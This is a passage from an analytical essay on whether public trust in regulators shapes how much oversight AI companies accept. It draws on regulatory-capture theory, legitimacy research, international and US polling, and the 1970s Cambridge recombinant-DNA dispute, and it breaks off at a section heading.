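# Does public trust in regulators change how much oversight AI labs accept?

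## The question and three rival answers

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Oversight of these companies means outside examination of their conduct by a body that can demand information, testing or changes. In February 2026, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Two labs have since asked for oversight, although one might expect companies to ignore or fight a regulator that the public distrusts. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models (The American Bazaar, 2026). In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements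 on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The question is whether public distrust made these requests more likely, made them less likely or had no effect.

### Four kinds of trust

Public trust in regulators is the share of people who expect a public body to regulate a technology competently and in their interest. It is easily confused with public trust in companies, partly because pollsters ask about both and get similar answers. In the same Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But the two lead people to ask for different things. Someone who distrusts the companies but has some faith in the state has reason to want a strong regulator. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made a similar argument in a letter to the Senate, saying that the labs "cannot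 be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", so government should set them. Someone who distrusts both may want strict rules that leave officials little discretion, or may give up on regulation altogether.

General trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Much cross-country economic research relies on it, but it is a belief about strangers, so a country can score high on it while its citizens think poorly of a particular agency.

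Another kind of trust is a company's own trust in its regulator, meaning its expectation that officials will be competent, predictable and fair to it. Löfstedt (2004), in *Risk Communication and Management in the Twenty-First Century*, gives an example. In 1949 the journal *Chemical and Industry* called Britain's alkali inspectors, who policed the chemical works, "a remarkable body of men" because the firms they inspected did not regard them as a mere nuisance. Officials and industry settled the rules behind closed doors, and inspectors had plenty of latitude on site. The public did not mind, and as late as 1979 only 4% of British respondents thought close collaboration between regulator and industry improper. After the food and health scandals of the 1990s, the same closeness became unacceptable. So practices that earn a company's trust, such as flexibility and private conversation, can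 lose the public's.

### What counts as accepting oversight

A company can welcome oversight in a speech and refuse it in practice. Five levels of acceptance keep the two apart:

1. Calling for oversight. Lehane's request for a national law is an example.
2. Signing a pledge. A lab promises a government that outside experts may test its models before release, though no law holds it to the promise.
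3. Carrying it out. The lab hands over the model, with enough time and access for the testers to find something.
4. Supporting binding law. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill, though a weaker version than the one Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported.
5. Obeying when it is costly. In the late 1970s US regulators prohibited ozone-depleting propellants in nonessential aerosols, a decision that affected nearly $3 billion worth of household products. Within three years nearly the whole American aerosol market had switched, according to Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*.

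Companies need not take these steps in order. A firm may support a law without having kept its earlier pledge, or strictly obey a law it opposed for years.

Words, signatures and conduct need separate scores because they demand such different amounts from a lab. A lab risks little by asking for a federal law when the president has already dismissed the need for one, as Donald Trump had, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The law may also require little that is new from the company requesting it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the burden of a law would fall mainly on smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, but even a law that copied current practice would stop a lab from dropping the practice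 when competition tightened.

Labs can also mean different things by the same phrase. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour independent testing, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a release, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's framework, published eight days later. Both companies score at level one despite this difference.

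### Two routes from public opinion to a company's decision

A handful of executives decide whether an AI lab accepts an audit, so public trust in a regulator can affect that decision only if something connects the two. The plausible connections are politics and the market.

Löfstedt describes how the political route worked in Europe. Scandals such as mad cow disease, a fatal cattle disease that spread to humans while British ministers insisted that it could not, destroyed much of the public's confidence in officials. People who distrust regulators perceive greater risks than people who trust them, so the public became more anxious about everything from farmed salmon to vaccines. Regulators who feared the next scandal then turned to more cautious rules. Companies therefore face a stricter law or the threat of one, and the threat can be enough to make a company act voluntarily in the hope that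 legislators will lose interest. Something like this may have happened with BPA, a chemical in plastics. The political scientist David Vogel writes in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary in The Regulatory Review of his book of that name, that many American companies phased out BPA voluntarily, and that these market responses and state rules may have reduced the pressure for stricter federal standards.

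The link between distrust and fear is the weakest here. Löfstedt reports a correlation, and alarm about a risk could just as well cause distrust of the officials in charge of it. His main figures on trust (in Britain, a fall from 39% in 1974 to 22% in 1996) also measure trust in policymakers in general rather than in the regulators of any one technology.

The market route doesn't require any change in the law. A regulator's approval helps a seller only if buyers believe it. When Monsanto brought genetically modified soybeans to a Europe still shaken by mad cow disease, one of its officials said of the earlier false reassurances about the disease, "That wound still has not healed." In 1999, after dioxin got into Belgian animal feed, all Belgian food products came off the shelves throughout Europe, including uncontaminated ones. A company that could lose sales this way has a selfish reason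 to want a regulator people trust, even a strict one.

AI labs may have a similar reason, with investors as the audience. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026, and analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour. OpenAI's representatives also argued that the labs need independent auditors if the government will not regulate. That makes sense for a company that wants outside approval and cannot get a useful form of it from Washington. Still, the market route depends on buyers knowing that a regulator has examined the product, which is far more obvious with a medicine than with a chatbot.

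The political and market routes can have opposite effects. Political pressure caused by low trust may frighten companies into accepting more oversight, but low trust also makes the regulator's approval less valuable in the market, which removes one reward for accepting oversight.

### Capture

The most cynical answer to the puzzle comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought firms most want the state to control the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Stigler also looked at weight limits on lorries in 48 states in the early 1930s and found them tighter where railway hauls were short and lorries threatened the railways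 most. His name is now associated with "regulatory capture", although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he never used the phrase in the article.

The capture hypothesis, applied to AI, is that labs accept the oversight they can shape, so formal acceptance may be high while the oversight itself is weak. The railway lawyer Richard Olney described the appeal of such oversight in 1892, when he advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. His reason was that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

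Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote that letter to warn against treating it as proof of capture. It shows what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission went on to do. They say anyone who alleges capture should offer a falsifiable model of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the industry benefits is far from enough, because every regulation redistributes income, so some group always benefits.

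The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss admit in a footnote that probably no case clears this very high bar without controversy. Charges of capture against AI laws are therefore unlikely to be proven, and it is more realistic to ask whether a given episode makes capture more or less believable. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. A law that suits the big labs and still catches some dangerous models would be weak capture, which they suspect is fairly common.

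On this view, low public trust is mostly a symptom of capture. Carpenter and Moss note that widespread belief in capture itself weakens trust in government. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a lab accepting demanding rules that it did not help write and could not soften, or continuing to cooperate after its regulator has repeatedly ruled against it. Stigler's own version is hard to refute with such evidence, because he treated burdensome regulations as exceptions that the same theory could explain.

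### Legitimacy

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people obey rules when nobody is watching. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, asked what they thought of the police and courts and how far they complied with the law, and re-interviewed 804 of them a year later. People were more likely to comply when they considered the authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler ranks people's own morality as the strongest influence on compliance, legitimacy second and the risk of punishment last. Legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. Chicago's traffic judges used to dismiss the cases of people who came to court, and Tyler found that these people were angry despite escaping a fine, because they had wanted a hearing.

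The legitimacy hypothesis is that companies and citizens accept authority they see as rightful and competent, so low trust weakens oversight. This generalises from Tyler's research on individuals, which may not apply to companies. A company has shareholders and a legal department, and it is unclear whether it feels obligations, though its staff may.

The sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition is easier to apply here because he wrote it for organisations. An organisation is legitimate when people generally perceive its actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of their society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, shortens this to "perceived appropriateness" and stresses that different audiences can judge the same organisation differently. A regulator might therefore look legitimate to the labs and not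 to the public, or the reverse. For public distrust to weaken oversight, the public's judgement has to matter to the labs, most likely because a regulator that few people will defend is easier to defy.

Regulated groups can also create distrust themselves. When Sweden's chemicals inspectorate wanted to ban certain hull paints on pleasure boats, the boating associations attacked the science and warned that owners would disobey, perhaps by sailing to Estonia for more harmful paint. Löfstedt, who evaluated the exercise, read this as an attempt to stop the ban by creating distrust. It failed, and his study found that the boat owners were happy to comply. If it had succeeded, low trust and weak oversight would have appeared together, and a researcher might easily have concluded that the low trust caused the weak oversight.

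The legitimacy hypothesis would be weaker if a lab accepted burdensome oversight from a body the public distrusts, or resisted oversight from a body the public trusts. Vogel reports that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, Americans trusted their officials less than Europeans trusted theirs, yet American rules on drugs, pesticides and car exhausts were often stricter. This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because strict laws don't show that companies followed them willingly.

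### Backlash

The third hypothesis, drawn from Vogel's own explanation for such patterns, is that low trust strengthens oversight. Distrust, usually after an alarming event that Vogel calls an "alarm bell", turns into public pressure, which brings stricter law or makes companies restrain themselves first. In 1962, after American regulators came close to approving thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, Congress made drug approval much slower and more expensive. After mad cow disease, the European Union decided in 2000 to set up a food safety authority.

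Alarm is only one of Vogel's three causes, along with the preferences of policymakers and the legal standards that a new rule has to meet, and he says that any answer must remain speculative. The other two causes matter in the United States, where he finds that partisan polarisation has paralysed much federal rule-making since the 1990s. A backlash there may get no further than the state legislatures. The hypothesis would be weaker if alarm and distrust both rose but neither stricter law nor corporate restraint followed over several years, or if the companies had tightened their practices before the alarm.

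The backlash and capture accounts can both be right about the same episode, at different levels of acceptance. Public anger may produce a commission, and the industry may then capture it, roughly as Olney recommended.

Writers on regulation also use "backlash" to mean nearly the opposite, resistance to a regulator that people find too intrusive. Tyler describes a long American tradition of defying intrusive laws, and Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating by threat can undermine people's own commitment to rules. Such resistance belongs with legitimacy. From here on, backlash means public pressure for more oversight.

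## What surveys show about distrust and the demand for regulation

If distrust strengthens oversight, as the backlash hypothesis claims, countries where people trust less should have more regulation. They do, at least for starting a business. *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. The paper compared the share of people in each country who gave the second answer with the number of steps required to open a business legally in 1999. Nordic and English-speaking countries had little distrust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have a lot of both. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps between countries. After allowing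 for income, education and population, a country with 30 percentage points more distrust has about 50% more steps.

The link between distrust and regulation is weaker for labour law. It does not hold among poor countries taken alone, partly because formerly communist countries combined high distrust with little regulation.

### Why people who distrust officials might want more of them

Aghion and colleagues use a small mathematical model to address an obvious objection to the idea that distrust produces regulation. People in low-trust countries usually think badly of their officials too, so it is unclear why they would want to give those officials more power.

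People in the model first become civic or uncivic, depending on what their families teach them. Each person then learns how productive they would be as an entrepreneur, a number *y* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Routine work produces 0. Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody, but an uncivic one, such as a polluter or a seller of dangerous goods, does damage *e*, which is greater than 1 and so always exceeds what the business produces. Everyone then votes on whether officials should control entry into business. The officials come from the same population and cannot tell who is civic. A civic official refuses every applicant to be safe. An uncivic official admits anyone who pays a bribe of 1/2, the amount that brings in the most money.

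Let α be the share of people who are civic. With no regulation everyone opens a business, and the average output, after subtracting the damage, is

A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

where ε is a tiny bonus that civic entrepreneurs earn. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant with *y* above 1/2 meets an uncivic official, which gives

R = ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e).

If *e* is 2 and we ignore ε, A is −1.5 and R is about −0.6 when nobody is civic. Every official in this society is corrupt, but people are still much better off with regulation, because the bribe keeps out the less productive half of the harmful businesses. Aghion and colleagues describe this low-trust case as "Government is bad, but business is worse." If 90% of people are civic, A is 0.3 and R is almost exactly zero, so people are better off without regulation. Regulation stops being the better option when about 73%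 are civic.

The vote also affects how people choose to behave. Civic people do slightly better without regulation because of the bonus, while uncivic people do better with it because they can both pay and collect bribes. Someone who expects to live among honest people therefore becomes honest and sees no need for rules, while someone who expects corruption learns to take part in it and votes for rules. The model has two stable outcomes. Either everyone is civic and nothing is regulated, or everyone is uncivic and entry is tightly controlled. A society close to one of these outcomes ends up there because each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

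### How well the evidence fits the model

Aghion and colleagues also tested the idea on individuals. They compared people of similar age, sex, education and income within the same country, in samples of 60,000 to 75,000. People who distrusted others were more likely to say that the government, rather than people themselves, should take more responsibility for providing for people. The difference was 0.16 of a point on a ten-point scale, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was 0.20 for distrust of companies and 0.03 for distrust of civil servants, which is indistinguishable from zero.

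The survey's closest measure of distrust in regulators is distrust of civil servants. The model is right that people who distrust officials can still want government control, but they want it because they distrust businesses and strangers, not because they distrust officials. One complication is that people who distrusted civil servants also tended to dislike competition. Countries where more people distrust civil servants do regulate more, but a pattern across countries need not hold among individuals within a country. The same problem arises with AI.

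The model also implies that regulation affects trust, which the paper examines using the end of communism. It treats the transition as a sudden cut in state control in places where trust was already low. In the model, such a cut raises corruption, makes people want the control back, and leaves fewer civic-minded people in the next generation. In a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, 81% of households said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by about 8 percentage points more in these countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more. But distrust of other people, which the model is about, rose by only 2.5 points more, and that difference could be due to chance. The paper says its findings confirm all the model's predictions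 about the transition, which seems too strong.

Aghion and colleagues say their evidence on demand for regulation is consistent with distrust causing regulation but does not prove it. They could find no outside factor that affects trust without also affecting regulation directly. Their findings are also hard to apply to AI labs, because the number of steps needed to open a shop is a poor guide to how strictly a government treats its largest companies. Established firms may even like such steps, which keep competitors out, as Stigler would have expected. In addition, they measure the rules that governments impose, which may be quite different from the rules that companies accept.

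"Regulation and Distrust" by Aghion and colleagues uses general trust as its main measure, but general trust is a poor guide to whom people trust with AI. In the World Values Survey of about 1990, Swedes distrusted each other less than people in any other country surveyed. In 2025, only 46% of Swedes trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, below the international average of 54%. In Chile and Mexico, which the paper places in its low-trust group, 67% did. This comparison is only rough because the two surveys are 35 years apart.

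### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The 2025 figures come from the polling firm Ipsos, which interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%. The United States had the lowest trust, at 31%, with Japan and Hungary just above.

In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their country to do so and 32% did not. In India 89% did, most of them "a lot", compared with only 22% in Greece.

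Answers to these questions partly reflect attitudes that have little to do with regulators. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did. In 19 of the 25, so did people who were more excited than concerned about AI. In Greece, the gap between the excited and the concerned was 35 points. Someone who says they trust their country to regulate AI may think the regulator is competent, support the party in power, or see little to worry about.

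People also trust some governments more than others to regulate AI. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Around four in ten Greeks trusted the EU, nearly twice as many as trusted their own country. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as the United States (44%). EU approval might therefore reassure a lab's customers more than US approval would, and about as much among Americans, though probably few of the Americans who trust the EU could describe what it requires.

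American polls disagree about how much the public trusts the government to regulate AI. In spring 2025, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, while Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to do so. If read as a series, Pew's own figures would show distrust falling from 62% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, then rising to 67% in February 2026, which would be an unusually large swing.

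The apparent shift in trust between Pew's surveys almost certainly didn't happen, because they asked different questions. The international survey asked about "the U.S." and counted people who trusted it "a lot or some", according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The American surveys asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" and counted people with "not too much" confidence as distrustful. A lukewarm person could easily count as trusting in one survey and distrustful in the other. A Fox News poll of registered voters found early in 2026 that 63% doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

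The Ipsos question also uses the word "responsibly" where Pew has "effectively", and people can think their government is able to regulate AI effectively without trusting it to do so responsibly. Pew found trust of about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, while Ipsos found 46% to 49%. So it makes little sense to compare figures from the two pollsters. Comparisons between countries within one poll are safer, and both polls found that Americans trust their government less than most people do, and Indians trust theirs more.

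### Trust beside the law

If low trust led to strict law, countries where trust is low should have adopted stricter AI rules. Ipsos's figures allow a crude check of this in six countries.

Poland (61%), Germany (49%) and Hungary (33%) all come under the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024. The United States (31%), by contrast, relies heavily on self-regulation by technology companies, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore (81%) lets companies try out AI services on a small scale under supervision, and how Japan (32%) was leaning toward soft rules for fear of holding back innovation.

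Among these six countries, AI rules are light where trust is very high and where it is very low, and a single strict law covers countries both above and below the international average. Distrustful countries therefore don't always regulate AI strictly, nor do they always avoid doing so. But six countries are too few to show a tendency in either direction, and they represent only four decisions because the three EU members share a law. The United States is also home to most of the leading labs, which may explain its light rules better than anything in the opinion polls. Regulation could also affect trust, if people trust their government more when it passes a law they approve of. Even across the 57 countries that Aghion and colleagues studied, distrust left two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

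### Two studies that seem to disagree

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation", and how much confidence they had in their national government. The average answer on regulation was 5.28, well above the midpoint of 4. People with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, after adjusting for country, age, education, income, political ideology and views about AI. The margin of error runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, which includes zero, so Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that trust in government does not shape support for regulation. Seeing AI as a high risk made a larger difference, of 0.63 points.

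Bullock and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They averaged three questions to measure support for slowing AI development and another three to measure support for outright bans, for instance on AI more intelligent than humans. They measured trust in government with a three-question index and estimated its effect while holding constant trust in AI companies, trust in AI itself, and demographic factors. For each additional standard deviation of trust in government, support for a slowdown rose by 0.23 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.20. When they also held perceived risk constant, these effects fell to 0.16 and 0.12. Perceived risk itself had an effect of 0.49 on support for a slowdown and 0.59 on support for bans.

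The disagreement is smaller than it looks, mostly because only one of the three questions in the trust index asks about trust. The other two ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who think regulation can work will naturally be more willing to support it, but they could believe that about a government they dislike. When Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with the trust question alone, the effects dropped to 0.08 or 0.09. By that estimate, two people who differ by two standard deviations in trust would differ by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point slowdown scale. Lundgren and Tallberg's margin of error allows for an effect that size.

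The studies also used different questions. Almost anyone, including people who want light rules, can agree that AI "requires regulation", whereas supporting a global ban on large data centres is a strong position. One sample covers seven countries, and the other covers only Americans in the first year of public alarm about chatbots. Both surveys capture a single point in time, so neither can show whether trust has any effect.

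In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 data, before anything is held constant, Americans who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI down, with a correlation of roughly −0.28. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and to see less risk. Trust in governments has a positive effect on support only in a comparison between people who trust companies and AI equally. That may be the right comparison for understanding how trust shapes a person's views, but the raw correlation is more relevant to legislators, who have to deal with voters as they are.

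The difference between countries is bigger still. For six of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, Ipsos also has a figure for trust:

| Country | Trust government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, spring 2025) | Agreement that AI requires regulation, 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
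| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |

Countries with less trust in AI regulators want more regulation, almost without exception. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern with general trust. There are good reasons to be cautious about the AI survey results. China, which had the strongest support for regulation (5.59), is missing from Ipsos's trust figures. More than half of the Indian respondents failed an attention check. And according to Stanford HAI, North Americans and Europeans tend to be more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere, which could produce both low trust and high demand for regulation. In that case, people who fear AI would want rules and doubt that anyone can write them, but their distrust would not cause the demand.

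Trust does seem to affect *who* people want to make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. People preferred proposals that put safety first to those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, and rules made by governments to rules made by technology firms by about 3 points. The preference for government rules was stronger among people who trusted their government. People in Brazil slightly preferred rules made by firms, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less able to cope with a complex technology.

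### When American Democrats and Republicans swapped places

A better test would track how demand for regulation changes when trust changes, and US polling comes close to providing one. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, those shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The shift seems to be largely because people judge regulators by who appoints them, although AI policy had also changed. Confidence in AI companies moved in the same directions but by less, with the share who had little or none rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats and falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

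If distrust creates demand for regulation, Democrats should have come to want more of it and Republicans less. If distrust makes people give up on regulation, the reverse should have happened.

Demand for regulation appears to have followed distrust. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which polls all fifty states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said not far enough, a 5-point gap. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 24-point gap.

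There are two problems with this. The partisan gap in trust had already reversed by the spring of 2025, when Pew's international survey found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI. If demand for regulation followed trust quickly, the parties should have been further apart on it that year. The survey questions also differ, and Annenberg's asks people to judge the government's record. A Democrat who thinks the Trump administration does too little about most things will probably say the same about AI, so the question partly measures distrust itself.

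Democrats and Republicans usually answer more alike when a question leaves out the government's record. In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans told Fox News (2026) that protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation. When the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an exception, a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Democrats may have become more worried about AI than Republicans, which would raise their demand for rules whatever they thought of the regulator.

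Democrats' distrust rose by 20 points in two years, and by 2026 they wanted more rules than Republicans did. Republicans had become more trusting, but a majority of them still wanted more regulation than they had. This reversal counts against the idea that distrust makes citizens give up on regulation. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) quotes a Pew figure for 2024, when 58% said that the government had not gone far enough, but that figure covers the whole country and so can't show which party moved. To test this properly, a pollster would have to ask both parties the same question about regulation in 2024 and again in 2026.

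### Mandatory tests, with somebody else running them

Majorities that are unusually large for American politics say they want compulsory safety tests for AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. At least three in five Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, which means many people must want to give this power to a government they don't think will use it well.

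Some of this comes from how pollsters ask. Verasight's supporters and opponents add up to 100%, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. In the same month The Center Square, a news service, found that only 45% of 2,585 registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI, compared with 65% in Annenberg's survey. But nearly a fifth of The Center Square's voters gave no opinion, against 1% in Annenberg's sample. Among people who did give one, the figures are 56% and 66%, which cuts the gap from 20 points to 10. Answers also depend on the alternative offered. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation, and 58% chose science and medicine. The question didn't mention safety tests, so few people were rejecting them.

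Even after a generous discount, a majority still supports compulsory testing. Distrust shows up in whom people choose as testers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that when Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of Americans said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that trust in government affects which regulator people prefer much more clearly than whether they want regulation. A distrusted government could therefore win more public support for a law that requires labs to use outside auditors than for one that relies on its own inspectors.

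Many people distrust the rules that AI companies propose for their industry. In a Verasight survey, 43% said these rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. The first group already believes something like the capture hypothesis. Their opinion isn't evidence for it, since another third of respondents said they didn't know enough to judge, but it does mean that a lab gains little public credit by calling for oversight.

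Public opinion has had a limited effect on what AI labs are required to do. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how popular each combination of their proposals would be. The least popular was national rules, made by technology firms, to promote innovation, which they consider the closest match to current American policy. Three months after Verasight found 89% support for independent review, OpenAI was still asking Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. Politicians have little reason to hurry, because voters who blame both parties equally are not much of a threat to either, and 39% of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

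Changes in the labs' conduct are also hard to connect to changes in trust, because overall trust has changed so little. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government's regulation of AI rose by 5 points, and distrust of AI companies did not change. A change that small is unlikely to have made any lab accept an audit it would otherwise have refused. High, steady distrust could still matter if an accident or a pending bill gave people something specific to demand.

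## Gene-splicing research and the city of Cambridge in the 1970s

In 1976 Harvard's plan for a new laboratory gave a distrustful public something specific to oppose. Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded with the strictest local rules on genetic research in the United States, yet a few years later biotechnology companies were choosing to move there. No pollster measured residents' trust in regulators at the time, so the evidence comes from hearings, official documents and later histories.

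The dispute was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides.

### Scientists write their own rules

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about gene splicing. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to warn him about using a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg dropped the experiment. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

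In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked biologists to postpone two sorts of experiment. As *Trust in Science* describes them, one would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and the other would do the same with DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of American medical research, to write safety guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but there is no known violation of it, according to Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*

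About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how gene-splicing research should resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Besides physical barriers, they wanted "biological containment", which Time's *Doomsday* described as using bacteria so disabled that they would die almost instantly outside a test tube. An NIH committee adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules on the day the conference ended.

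NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory, and specified how weakened the bacteria had to be. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded researchers, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, though other federal agencies later applied them to research they funded.

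NIH could hold up or end a grant, and the penalties did not always fall on the people who had broken the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School thought the dangers were imaginary but followed the guidelines. NIH still froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months while investigators sorted out a missing document. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, accidentally broke the guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene with carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work. When a reporter exposed the breach that autumn, NIH investigated and took no further action.

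### Why Cambridge did not leave it to NIH

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and announced the required public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then learned of it.

Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put worksites. He suspected that his own father had died of a disease contracted at work. When a Harvard biochemist assured a hearing that the research was safe, Vellucci replied that he remembered millions of dead fish in the Charles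 River from his childhood. These details come from *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of how the city and its biotechnology firms dealt with each other.

Distrust of NIH is harder to document than distrust of Harvard. The clearest statement comes from Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who complained that NIH was not accountable to the public and that it both guided and funded research, according to Chira in *Red Tape and DNA*. An agency that exists to promote research has a reason to see safety rules as a burden. Its main penalty, withdrawing a grant, also stops work it wants done. NIH had also filled the committee that drafted the guidelines mostly with biomedical researchers.

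The suspicion grew in 1978, when NIH proposed relaxing the guidelines while Congress was considering bills on the subject. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth called this a political move to soften the standards before any law took effect. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals predated the bills.

NIH was largely right about the danger. In 1981 Congress's technology office concluded that the early fears of dangerous new microbes were ill-founded, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported. But nobody in Cambridge could have known that in 1976, and reassurance from an agency funding the work was never going to be very persuasive.

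### The citizens' board

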